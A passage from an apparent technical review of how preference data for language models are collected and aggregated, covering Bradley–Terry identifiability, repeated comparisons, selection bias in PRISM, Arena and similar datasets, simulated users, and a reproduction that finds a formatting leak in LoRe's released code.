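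They tested this on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The distributions showed where the two aims conflict. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a chatbot break its rules) exploit this conflict. When the researchers penalised answers with widely spread scores, the model ranked jailbroken answers first much less often. But the method learns from anonymous comparisons, so a wide spread could come from lasting differences between people or from individual indecision.

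### Why one comparison each does not fix the average

Anonymous comparisons don't even reveal which answer has the higher average reward. Suppose answer A's reward is 2 units higher than B's for 60% of users, and B's is 4 units higher than A's for the other 40%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second picks it 2% of the time, so A wins 53.6% of comparisons. But the average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so B has the higher average reward.

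This mismatch arises because the logistic curve flattens out. Doubling a preference from 2 to 4 raises the chance of acting on it only from 88% to 98%, so a single vote barely reflects how much more the second group cares. A would also win 53.6% of the time if everyone favoured it by 0.14. Having each person compare the same pair a second time separates these two populations, but it can't separate the first population from a third one.

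| Population | Average advantage of A | A wins a single comparison | Both for A | One each | Both for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% favour A by 2, 40% favour B by 4 | −0.4 | 54% | 47% | 14% | 39% |
| Everyone favours A by 0.14 | 0.14 | 54% | 29% | 50% | 22% |
| 55% favour A by 2.44, 45% favour B by 2.57 | 0.2 | 54% | 47% | 14% | 39% |

With slightly more precise figures, the first and third rows match exactly. Two comparisons are therefore enough to show that users are divided, but not to show which answer is better on average.

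Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility this can cost. They put every user's utilities between 0 and 1, and a constant β converts differences in utility into log-odds. If each user gives one comparison, then for every training method there is some population in which the best answer's average utility is at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

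times what the method achieves, even with unlimited users. For β = 5, that is a factor of about 2.5. This is a worst case, and a population with milder disagreements would lose less.

More comparisons per user don't necessarily help. Gölz and colleagues show that the same bound applies to any method that satisfies a relaxed version of a common voting rule. The rule forbids choosing an option that loses to every other option head to head. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback satisfies the relaxed version. In the 60/40 example, B loses the head-to-head vote, so a method that follows this rule will choose A even if the repeated answers clearly show how strongly the minority prefers B.

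### What a second label from the same person adds

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that anonymous data can't reveal how answers rank by average reward, whatever continuous function links rewards to choices. Changing the shape of the logistic curve would therefore not solve the problem. The paper also shows that a broad class of estimators, including most practical ones, cannot learn from anonymous data how much the reward gap between two answers varies across users.

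Two labels from each person are enough to estimate that variation. Let J₁ be the chance that a random user picks B both times, and J₂ the chance that she picks B and then A. Since J₁ + J₂ is the chance that she picks B the first time, J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance of users' chances of picking B. Dividing this by the squared slope of the logistic function at the average reward gap gives the approximate variance of the reward gaps. Shirali and colleagues use this to correct direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a small simulation with three types of user, the correction moved the chatbot's choices towards the answers with the highest average reward.

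The approximation works best when disagreement is mild. In the 60/40 example, the true variance is 8.6, but the approximation gives about 3.1, even if we supply the correct average gap of −0.4.

If the developer can get one vote from every type of user on every pair, they can recover the average preference. Suppose three types favour A by 2 and two favour B by 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that all five vote for A divided by the chance that all five vote for B is e raised to the sum of the gaps, which is e^(6 − 8) = e^(−2). Unanimous votes for B are therefore about seven times as common as unanimous votes for A, and the logarithm of that ratio gives the sum. But only about one pair in 540 produces a unanimous vote. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every training objective of this direct kind that reliably finds the best chatbot must ignore the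 pairs on which types disagree. They suggest learning a reward model for each type and averaging them, which wastes less data.

### How many repetitions are enough

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, October 2026) shows that the number of times each person must compare the same pair is of order log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that we want to detect. An obvious method, which estimates each person's utility gap within its possible range and averages the estimates, can need of order 1/Δ² repetitions. Ignoring constants, for a difference of 0.01, log(1/Δ) is about 4.6 and 1/Δ² is 10,000.

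The improved methods rest on a series for the log-odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σ [p^k − (1 − p)^k] / k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Here p^k is the chance that a user picks A k times in a row. For each k, we take the share of users who pick A k times in a row, subtract the share who pick B k times in a row, and divide by k. The average gap is therefore the sum of these terms over every k. If we stop after d repetitions, the error shrinks exponentially with d, though it can shrink slowly when some preferences are strong. In the 60/40 example, the sum is 0.07 after one term, rises to 0.12 after three, and turns negative only at the twelfth. An early dataset from Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, had fewer than three votes per user.

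No method can avoid the logarithm. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations whose chances of picking A share their first d moments but whose average gaps have opposite signs, as in the first and third rows of the table. However, the average person may need far fewer repetitions. Their randomised method draws the number of repetitions for each person and divides each later term by the probability of reaching it. This is inverse propensity weighting with propensities the developer knows exactly. In one set of simulations, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person, though a few people had to give many more.

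All this assumes that everyone's log-odds are on the same scale, but careful readers choose more consistently, which gives them larger log-odds for the same strength of preference. We can't tell care from strength of preference even by repeating the same comparisons without limit. If the 40% who favour B by 4 are just more careful than the others, their true gap might be 2, and the average would favour A by 0.4.

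### What disagreement can mean

A 50–50 split could come from people who answer at random, from two opposed camps, or from people who have no preference but are forced to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases. A developer would want to average out the noise in the first case, personalise in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

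Repeated labels from the same person show how much of the disagreement is lasting. In the 60/40 example, two random people disagree about 50% of the time, while one person disagrees with herself 14% of the time. The 36-point difference comes from stable differences between people. If everyone favoured A by 0.14, both figures would be 50%. Repeated labels can't show how many people have no preference, but adding a "neither" button can. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both to measure all three quantities, though they checked this only on synthetic data built to fit their assumptions.

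Both October papers treat a person's repeated choices as independent, which is a problem because people remember what they chose. Someone who chose at random the first time may remember her choice and repeat it, and so look like a firm supporter of that answer. The developer can wait before asking again, or disguise the pair, but then it is hard to be sure that the second question is equivalent to the first.

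### Different questions instead of repeated ones

Varying the questions avoids the memory problem if we assume more about rewards. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the developer can ask about any combination of them. One comparison per user then identifies the average weights, and two identify the whole distribution. This is consistent with the results on coins because each person gets a different random question, and the vote shares across all combinations provide information that repeating one question can't.

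It also doesn't contradict Gölz and colleagues, because Ge and colleagues require every user's list of weights to have the same geometric length, so no user can care more strongly overall than another. A 60/40 split like the one above can still arise on a single pair, but votes on pairs that differ in other ways then supply the missing information about the average. However, learning the whole distribution from two comparisons takes many users. For ten features and the third moment, Ge and colleagues' upper bound on the number needed is in the hundreds of billions.

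Another option is to ask people to choose among three answers. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution across users, and examines whether choices reveal which answers the same people tend to like. Suppose every pair of the answers A, B and C splits 50–50. If the rewards for all three are unrelated and equally variable, each wins a three-way choice a third of the time. If the same people like A and B almost equally, C wins about half the time, because A and B split the choices of people who prefer them to C. Pairwise choices look the same in both cases. Knowing the correlation helps with personalisation, because a developer can use it to predict that a user who liked A will like B.

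### The people who never answer

Even a precise distribution doesn't identify who holds which values. It can also be wrong about the population, because it describes only those who respond. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers have little use for information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The poorer students who need that information are too few among the raters to change the result.

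Collecting more answers per person doesn't correct the bias from who chooses to respond. Suppose half of all users want short answers and half want long ones, but 40% of the first group give feedback and only 10% of the second do. Then 80% of respondents want short answers, and asking them more questions will only make that estimate more precise. Because only a quarter of users responded, their feedback shows only that between 20% and 95% of all users want short answers, without further assumptions. Requiring two or more answers from each person can make the problem worse, because it excludes everyone who answered only once.

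### The population as a starting point for each user

Defenders of the population view reply that the distribution can serve as a prior, the developer's best guess about a new user before she has answered anything. Her answers then move the estimate away from the population average. Statisticians call this a hierarchical Bayesian model, with one level for the population and another for each user, treated as a random draw from that population.

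Suppose that the chance p of picking the shorter answer follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters a and b. If a user picks the shorter answer k times out of n, the estimate of her p is

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

The prior therefore counts as a + b extra choices, a of them for the shorter answer. In the table, the user always picks the shorter answer, while the population picks it 50% of the time on average. Tastes vary widely when a = b = 2, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, which falls to 8 points when a = b = 20.

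| Her record | Her own average | Estimate if tastes vary widely | Estimate if tastes are similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | 100% | 60% | 51% |
| 4 out of 4 | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| 40 out of 40 | 100% | 95% | 75% |

This movement towards the average is called shrinkage. Tian and colleagues compare it to a result by the statistician Charles Stein, who showed that shrinking many separate estimates towards their common average can reduce their total squared error. The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much people differ. A single answer from each person can't reveal this, because both populations would show 50%. A developer needs at least two answers from some users to know how far to trust one user's record.

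Despite the limit on moments, learning the distribution from t answers per person is enough to predict a new user's answers up to her t-th, because those predictions depend only on the first t moments. In both of the populations that shared three moments, a user who has picked the shorter answer twice has a 70% probability of picking it again. The predictions do not differ until her fourth answer, when the probability after three short choices is 73% in one population and 79% in the other.

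Shrinkage reduces error on average but can increase it for people with unusual values. When each user gives four answers and tastes vary widely, shrinkage reduces the typical error across the population from 22 to 16 percentage points. For a user who picks the shorter response 95% of the time, it raises the typical error from 11 to 23 points.

A prior learned from respondents also biases the estimates for everyone else. Suppose the developer's data suggest an average preference of 80% for short answers because people who prefer long ones rarely respond, and the prior has the weight of four observed choices. After a new user picks the long answer once, the model still estimates her preference for short answers at 64%, whereas a prior centred on the true average of 50% would give 40%. She would have to choose the long answer three times before the estimate fell below 50%, and people who share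 her preference seldom give feedback.

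## Who rates what in real preference collections

The four approaches disagree about whether the gaps in real preference data depend on the missing values. Radio listeners' and coat shoppers' ratings of randomly chosen songs and coats showed that they had selected what they rated. For chatbots, we have to judge this mainly from how researchers collected the data: who took part, who wrote the prompts, and who could leave an answer unrated.

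### Four collections

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid crowdworkers to talk to 21 language models. Each participant filled in a survey and was then asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at a time for the participant to score.

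Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired annotators in five countries to create Community Alignment, the preference dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The annotators picked the best of four answers. The researchers wrote some of the opening prompts, and the annotators wrote the other opening prompts and all later ones.

The other two collections come from public websites where volunteers compare two anonymous models. Arena opened in spring 2023 and had gathered over 3 million votes by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena's data up to January 2024. The French government opened a similar site in October 2024, described in *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026).

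| | PRISM | Community Alignment | Arena, to January 2024 | compar:IA, to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,500 crowdworkers born in 75 countries, at £9 an hour | 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, at $28–90 an hour | 90,051 unpaid voters | Unpaid visitors, over 300,000 in all |
| Who dropped out | 104 people after the survey | Training and attention tests screened annotators | Roughly nine in ten visitors never voted | Visitors can leave without voting |
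| Who wrote the prompts | Participants | Researchers and annotators | Visitors | Visitors, who used a suggested prompt less than 6% of the time |
| Which answers people saw | Up to four random models, then two answers from the favourite | Four answers, most of them written to differ in the opening turn | Two models, often evenly matched | Two anonymous models |
| Was rating optional? | No, it was part of the paid task | No, it was part of the paid task | Yes | Yes |
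| Comparisons per person | Median 19 | Median 67 | Mean 2.7 | Untraceable without accounts |
| Items that several people rated | 40 answers | 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each | Chance repeats | Chance repeats and reused suggestions |

The amount of information in a "comparison" varies between collections. Someone who scores four answers in PRISM produces six pairs, but only three of the differences between the scores are independent. Someone who picks one of four answers in Community Alignment shows that they prefer it to the other three, but not how they rank those three.

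The number of pairs per person also varies widely around the medians. In the PRISM test set that Eldagla and colleagues used, 1,029 participants had between 8 and 32 pairs each, with a median of 15. They also used 200 English-language annotators from Community Alignment who each had at least 50 usable pairs. The median annotator in this group had 225 pairs, and 37 had 250 or more. That could be enough to estimate eight user weights if the pairs vary in the right ways, but two or three votes from an Arena user are too few.

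### Who takes part

Of the 1,500 people who completed the PRISM survey, 1,396 went on to the conversations. The missing 104 add only a little uncertainty about the whole group. If 60% of those who stayed prefer short answers, the figure for all 1,500 must lie between 56% and 63%, whatever the other 104 prefer.

Attackers twice overloaded the study's website, interrupting participants for reasons unrelated to their tastes. Most of those affected came back hours or days later to finish. Gaps from an attack like this are about as close to missing completely at random as real data get.

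The larger selection happened earlier, during recruitment. About 100,000 people on the platform Prolific met the study's language and residence criteria, and the 1,500 participants chose this task from those on offer. Kirk and colleagues asked Prolific for samples that matched the American and British censuses, but the American sample still had too many white and middle-aged people. Resampling to reduce the imbalance left 230 Americans. Even a perfect match on age, sex and ethnicity would not correct for differences in taste between crowdworkers and other people in the same groups.

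On volunteer sites, far more people leave no ratings. Google Analytics had counted over a million Arena users by March 2024, about eleven times the number who had voted by January. Some of the non-voters used a chat mode without voting. If 60% of voters prefer short answers, the share among all users could be anywhere from about 5% to 96%.

The votes are probably also spread unevenly across voters. For example, the mean would be 2.7 votes if nine in ten voters voted once and the rest voted 18 times each. Those frequent voters would have cast two-thirds of the votes, and any ranking that counts votes equally would mostly reflect their tastes.

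Visitors to compar:IA receive no pay, rankings or badges. Termignon and colleagues take this as a sign that the data reflect spontaneous interest, but schools and universities use the site heavily, and science, technology and education account for about a third of its topics. The mix of voters could also change a lot within a year, because a national digital-skills programme was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students during 2026. Termignon and colleagues warn that self-selection affects their ranking of models.

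Model rankings can depend on which collection is used. When Kirk and colleagues applied one ranking method to both PRISM and Arena data, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr-7B did significantly better. They suggest that the prompts, the people or the incentives could explain this, but all three differ between the collections, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

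### When people write their own prompts

PRISM participants wrote 8,011 opening prompts, of which 7,811 were different. Kirk and colleagues grouped prompts from different people by meaning. With their strictest setting, which allows little more than differences in capitals and punctuation, they found 154 groups averaging 3.7 prompts each, or about 7% of all prompts. The largest group was greetings such as "Hello", followed by "Does God exist?" and a question about abortion, with 14 prompts each.

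Two people must also see the same answer to fill the same column of the feedback matrix. This happened for only 40 answers, many of them replies to greetings. If each person is counted once per answer, these answers account for 112 of the 68,371 ratings, or fewer than two in a thousand. Almost every column has ratings from only one person, so ordinary matrix completion has very little overlap between users to learn from, and a model has to connect users through the text of the answers.

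Letting participants write their own prompts also confounds the topic with the person. Kirk and colleagues tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted what people asked about, controlling for conversation type. They found that 11% of these links were significant, compared with the 1% or so expected by chance at their significance threshold. Older participants asked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. Still, 84% of the groups of similar prompts in their main analysis came from participants at least as diverse as a random draw. Demographics therefore explain only part of who asks what, and personal interests may account for much of the rest.

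The mixing matters because the quality of a model's answers depends on the topic. Zephyr-7B ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. If Anna asks only about abortion and Ben only about recipes, her scores may favour Zephyr-7B and his may favour Claude 2, even if they would agree about every answer to the same prompt. PRISM reduces this problem by asking everyone for the same three types of conversation, though participants did not follow the quota exactly, and 39% of conversations were unguided. Analysts can also use PRISM's survey, in which participants describe their values and how they want a model to behave. Volunteer sites have no comparable information about their voters.

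In PRISM, the scores also determined which model the participant talked to next. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have given the top score to an offensive model because it seemed more interesting to talk to. Such a score would be a poor guide to the answers that person wants from an assistant.

### Shared prompts and varied answers

In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the same four answers to each of 2,582 prompts. These judgements make up at least 25,820 (11%) of the 233,319 comparisons. This overlap lets researchers see how people disagree about the same text. It covers only the first turn of a conversation, because annotators wrote every later prompt themselves.

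Zhang and colleagues also ran a survey with a design closer to the statistical ideal. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the same five countries, matching each country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each person received 20 prompts drawn at random from a common set of 60, so every person-prompt cell had a known propensity of one third. For each prompt, they chose among four fixed answers. Two participants shared between six and seven prompts on average, and each prompt received about 5,000 choices.

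Among participants, the data left out by this draw are missing completely at random, but the analysis then introduces some selection. Three of the four answers were handwritten to represent positions on a scale of values, and the fourth was a language model's default reply. The main results exclude every case in which a participant chose the default, so a person's score describes her values only on the prompts where she preferred a handwritten answer. The paper also reports results that include the default.

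Shared prompts do not help if all the answers are alike. Zhang and colleagues measured whether sets of four answers from the same model covered four kinds of values. Traditional values, which emphasise religion and custom, are the opposite of secular-rational values. Survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, are the opposite of self-expression values. With random sampling, only 15% of sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. When the researchers asked a single model to write four answers that represented diverse values, these shares rose to 60% and 53%.

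Suppose a grieving user wants a reply that draws on her faith, but all four answers are secular. She can still pick one, so her data has no missing entry for that prompt. But her choice doesn't show how much she values replies that draw on faith, just as comparing only equally warm answers doesn't show how much a user values warmth.

Zhang and colleagues tested the consequences by having GPT-4o relabel PRISM's opening answers as a judge who always favoured one of the four kinds of values. Chatbots trained on these labels beat their untrained versions only about half the time, even though the answers came from 21 different models. When the answers to the same prompts were deliberately varied, they won about 70–90% of the time. The same artificial judge provided the labels and graded the results, so the experiment isolates the effect of which answers were shown and does not measure how well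 the method learns from people. It shows that drawing models at random, as PRISM did, can leave gaps in the answers that no weighting would fill.

Arena chooses its pairs of models to make the ranking more precise, so it pairs models of similar strength more often than others. It also changes the sampling weights as models are added and retired, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. Because Arena sets the probability of each pair, Chiang and colleagues can apply inverse propensity weighting with known propensities. This corrects for which models people saw, but not for who voted or what they asked.

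### How consistent people are

When a participant scores the same answer twice, the difference between the scores is a direct measure of noise. PRISM has 44 accidental cases of this, in which two or three models gave a participant identical answers to the same prompt. The participant's scores for these answers differed by 5.8 points on average on the 100-point scale. The median difference was 1 point, but a quarter of the differences were more than 6.

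So if a developer turned every score difference into a preference, at least half of these pairs of identical answers would have a winner. Kirk and colleagues recommend treating gaps below a threshold of 5 to 10 points as ties. The threshold matters most in later turns, where both answers come from the same model and the scores are closer together.

The 44 cases mainly measure how precisely people can place a slider, since the identical answers were on the screen together. They probably understate how much a person's judgements vary with the day, their mood and how carefully they read.

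When different people scored the same answer, the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 35 points. Differences in values don't explain all of that gap. Eight participants rated the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and their scores ranged from 21 to 100. Some people may use the slider more harshly, and others may have seen the greeting beside better alternatives. Kirk and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from the data whether someone scores harshly or is served badly by all the models. Subtracting each person's average score would correct for harsh scoring, but it would also hide cases where all the models serve someone badly.

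Noise limits how well any personal model can predict choices, even with unlimited data. Let s be the chance that a person makes the same choice when she sees a pair again, without remembering her first choice. If she is equally uncertain about every pair and picks her usual favourite with probability p, then

s = p² + (1 − p)².

If she repeats her choices 80% of the time (s = 0.8) and is equally consistent on every pair, p is about 0.89, so a perfect model of her tastes would predict about 89% of her choices. If she is instead certain about some pairs and chooses at random on the others, she must be certain about 60% of pairs to reach the same s, and the best possible accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. In general, the maximum accuracy lies between s and (1 + √(2s − 1))/2. At s = 0.7, that is between 70% and 82%.

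Personalisation can improve accuracy by at most the gap between this ceiling and a shared model's accuracy. If people repeat 70% of their choices and a shared model already predicts 67%, a perfect personal model could add between 3 and 15 percentage points. Without repeated questions, we cannot tell whether a personal model that adds nothing has failed to learn a person's tastes or has almost nothing left to predict. This makes it harder to interpret Eldagla and colleagues' result that per-user terms gave no reliable gain on PRISM or Community Alignment.

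### What kind of missingness each collection has

Selection seems to depend on unobserved values at some steps of these collections and not at others. After a PRISM participant wrote an opening prompt, randomly chosen models answered it, and she had to score their answers. The average participant rated 14 of the 21 models, and Kirk and colleagues treat the ratings of the others as missing at random. That is reasonable for opening turns, with the small exception that the website dropped any answer that took more than 30 seconds. Slow answers may have been longer than average, and participants tended to score longer answers higher, so the dropped answers may have been slightly better than the ones they saw.

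In later turns, the choice of model depended on the participant's recorded scores, so these gaps are also missing at random.

The missing-at-random assumption is harder to defend for the choice of prompt. Participants' interests and values affect what they ask about, and even a detailed survey records them incompletely. For a reward function that covers every topic, PRISM's missing ratings are therefore probably missing not at random, and positivity fails in practice for topics that a participant would never raise. A participant's scores on the topics they do raise can still be right on average, as with the user who asked for horror stories and rated them all.

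Community Alignment has the same weakness wherever annotators wrote the prompts. Ratings of its shared openings are plausibly missing at random, if the researchers assigned the openings without regard to annotators' tastes. These ratings are therefore the best data in the four collections for comparing individuals, but they cover only topics the researchers chose.

On Arena and compar:IA, people decide whether to vote after reading the answers, so their decision can depend on how much they liked the answers. Arena's "tie" and "both are bad" buttons give undecided or disappointed visitors a way to respond, but a bored visitor can still close the page. The votes are therefore probably missing not at random. This inference rests on the sites' design, since nobody can compare the recorded votes with the ones never cast.

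The public data allow partial checks. All 1,500 PRISM participants completed the survey, so an analyst can test whether the 104 who then left differed in age or stated preferences, though not whether they would have scored answers differently. The French site publishes conversations and votes as separate datasets, which should help researchers study the kinds of conversation that end without a vote. Arena's vote data include only conversations that ended in a vote, and an earlier release of a million conversations from the same group has no votes.

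Outsiders also cannot always tell which votes came from the same person. Chiang and colleagues identify suspicious voters by IP address, which a household may share. On compar:IA, a short-term session ID is the only link between votes, so someone who returns the next week appears to be a new person. In workshops, a group may also discuss the answers, so one vote could reflect several people's views. Researchers can use these votes to help estimate which answers visitors prefer on average, but not to follow one person's values over time.

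The public release of compar:IA data also leaves out any conversation in which an automated filter detects personal information, along with its votes. This removes about 5% of conversations. Many of them probably concern health, family or work, where a person's own values matter most. Researchers can request the unfiltered data, but those who use only the public version cannot check whether people vote differently in these conversations.

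## Simulated users and real users compared

Few real datasets contain enough comparisons from one person to test a personal reward model, so researchers often use simulated users. Their choices come from a reward function that the experimenter sets or from a language model playing a character. Simulated users can answer as many questions as the experimenter likes, and if the experimenter set the reward function, they can check the fitted one against it. But a method that works for simulated users may fail for people if the simulation leaves out whatever makes people hard to predict.

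### How researchers build simulated users

The most controlled approach defines each simulated user's reward function using directions in the embedding itself. For each of ten concepts, Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of answers that differed only in that concept, and used the average difference between their embeddings as the concept's direction. They then gave each of 60 simulated users positive weights on a few concepts and negative weights on a few others, rejecting any user too similar to another. All 60 judged answers from one pool of 1,200. If each user had judged answers written specifically for that user, a shared model could have succeeded just by identifying the tailored answer.

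A language model can also simulate a user. Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4o the self-reported traits of 1,500 PRISM participants and selected 2,262 prompts on controversial subjects. For each prompt, a second model rewrote an existing answer to suit one randomly chosen participant. Fifty simulated participants then judged each pair of answers, which produced about 110,000 choices. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the profiles of PRISM participants who had returned for a new experiment, to compare each person with a simulated twin. However, a profile may predict a person's choices poorly. *Drift* (2025) points out that the persona in a PRISM profile is not guaranteed to match the one the participant applied when rating.

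Existing reward models can also serve as simulated users, as in PersonalLLM. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats eight reward models as eight users. It also uses P-SOUPS, a dataset whose simulated users have opposite preferences on expertise, informativeness and style.

| Simulated population | Disagreement | Steadiness | How users get their pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
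| Planted directions, Eldagla and colleagues | On 37% of distinct pairs, two users want opposite answers | Perfect | From a shared pool, without pairs that leave the user nearly indifferent |
| Role-played PRISM profiles, Shenfeld and colleagues | Prompts selected for controversy | Depends on GPT-4o | A sample of 50 users judges each pair |
| P-SOUPS, tested by Dong and colleagues | Users disagree on 100% of pairs | Perfect | Several users judge each pair |
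| PersonalLLM, tested by Dong and colleagues | Users disagree on 87% of pairs | Perfect | Several users judge each pair |
| Simulated twins, Kirk and colleagues | Follows from real profiles | Changes with the order of the options | They judge the person's own conversations, or start new ones |

Personalisation is easier with most of these simulated populations than with real people. The simulated users differ a lot, and in the planted populations they differ in only a few ways, so a low-rank model fits them well. Planted users also never contradict themselves. Their tastes are directions in the same embedding that the reward model uses, so the embedding captures everything that matters to them.

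Role-played users' rankings depend more on a chatbot's position than real users' rankings do. When GPT-4o role-played a participant and held its own conversations with four chatbots, it ranked the chatbot in the first position best in 45% of trials and the one in the last position best in 7%. Human participants ranked the chatbot in each position best close to 25% of the time, as we would expect if position had no effect.

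None of these simulated users decides whether to answer, but the pairs are not always a random sample. Eldagla and colleagues dropped a pair when the user's two rewards were nearly equal, so the missing pairs depend on her reward function and are by definition missing not at random. This does no harm here, since her choices contain no noise and the rule treats both answers alike, but it removes the hardest pairs from the test. In the condition where GPT-4o's twins chose their own topics, they favoured universal basic income and work-life balance, while only people raised subjects such as abortion and Israel–Palestine. None of these designs reproduces a real user who reads an answer, feels mildly pleased and moves on without rating it. Even ImplicitRM's simulated copies gave every liked answer the same chance of a reaction.

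### Separating shared tastes from personal ones

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, measures how much the personal part of a reward model contributes. It splits each user's weights w_u on the shared basis V in two:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

The population term w̄ is the same for everyone, and the personal term δ_u is the difference between user u's weights and w̄. Suppose the population's weights on brevity and warmth are 1 and 1, and Anna's are 1 and 0.5. Her personal term is then 0 and −0.5. If we set it to zero, we predict her choices from the population's weights alone, and the resulting loss of accuracy measures how much personalisation improved the predictions for her.

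The program fits V, w̄ and all the personal terms together by minimising

−(average log-likelihood of the choices) + λ_pop × ‖V w̄‖² + λ_δ × (average of ‖V δ_u‖² over users).

Raising the penalty λ_δ pulls each user's reward towards the shared population reward, while raising λ_pop limits the size of that shared reward. The researchers chose both values using validation data.

They applied the method to PRISM and to 200 Community Alignment annotators, using embeddings from a frozen eight-billion-parameter reward model. On Community Alignment, they held out a fifth of the conversation turns for testing and repeated the fit with five random seeds and up to 20 basis columns.

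Personal directions were necessary to predict the simulated users' choices well. In one run, a single direction fitted to everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, a direction fitted to the individual user predicted 91%, and the user's true direction predicted 100%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. In the real-user datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, that advantage was about zero.

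On Community Alignment, the full model predicted about 67% of held-out choices, against 64% for the pretrained reward model. Setting every personal term to zero changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, so the population term accounted for all of the gain.

An overly strong penalty could have caused this by suppressing the personal terms, so the researchers varied λ_δ from 16 down to 0. Even with no penalty, the personal terms contributed −0.0012 ± 0.0024. Too little data from the typical annotator could also have caused it, but the terms didn't help for the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

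To see whether personal terms help new users, Eldagla and colleagues fitted the basis and the population term to 140 annotators, then learned only a personal term for each of the other 60. The population term alone predicted 66.6% of the newcomers' choices. Adding a personal term learned from five comparisons lowered this to 65.4%, and one learned from 50 gave 66.1%. The 1.2-point drop at five comparisons is within the variation between runs (±1.3 points), so we can't be sure that learning a personal term does harm, but it didn't help at any of the four numbers of comparisons they tried.

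### A planted taste in real data

A null result could mean that the method cannot find personal tastes in data like PRISM's. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial taste to the data. They chose a direction in the embedding and removed whatever preference the real choices showed along it. They then divided the participants into two groups and added a signal to every comparison, so that one group consistently favoured the direction and the other consistently opposed it.

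Accuracy rose from 0.54 with no signal to 0.83 with a signal half as long as the median difference between two real answers. At that length, the method also matched 99% of users to the correct group. Each user had only 15 comparisons, so a small amount of data can reveal a personal taste.

But the planted taste was extremely strong. If a difference between two answers were spread evenly over the embedding's 4,096 dimensions, its component along any one direction would be about 1/64 of its length. The planted component was half the length, or 32 times as large. It was also free of noise and split people into two groups with opposite tastes. The only other strength tested was eight times as large, so the experiment does not show how weak a taste the method could detect.

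Accurate prediction also doesn't mean that the method has found a person's values. In a further test on simulated users, the researchers compared each fitted direction with every user's true direction. About half of the fitted directions were closest to a different user's true direction. The researchers found something similar with real people when they split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37 (identical directions score 1), yet their accuracies on the same test pairs were within 0.2 percentage points. In 4,096 dimensions, quite different directions can give nearly the same predictions. A system could therefore predict Anna's choices well and still describe her values wrongly, and its predictions might fail on answers unlike those it was fitted to.

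### The formatting error in LoRe's data

Bose and colleagues had reported better results for LoRe on real users. Eldagla and colleagues tried to reproduce them with the released code and found an error in how it prepared the data. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list. When it converted both to text, the rejected answer kept the list's punctuation:

- chosen: Paris is the capital.
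- rejected: ['Paris is the capital.']

A model could therefore pick out the chosen answer in every pair without learning anything about preferences. Held-out testing did not expose the problem because the test pairs had the same brackets. Every column of the shared basis converged on a single direction that detected the brackets. When both answers were formatted the same way, held-out accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, roughly the accuracy of the pretrained reward model. Correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that the error had affected their published accuracies.

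Eldagla and colleagues corrected a second mistake in the code. LoRe can pull its basis towards the scoring direction of the pretrained reward model, but the code had loaded a column from an internal layer instead. On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, so it had largely memorised the training pairs.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, had already reported that LoRe's released code did not reproduce its gains over a shared model. They had also written their own version, which matched LoRe's accuracy on a simpler set-up almost exactly (55.59% against 55.55%), so a faulty copy is unlikely to explain the missing gains. These errors remove some of the main evidence that a shared basis helps real users, though they do not refute the idea.

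### Personal and shared models on other data

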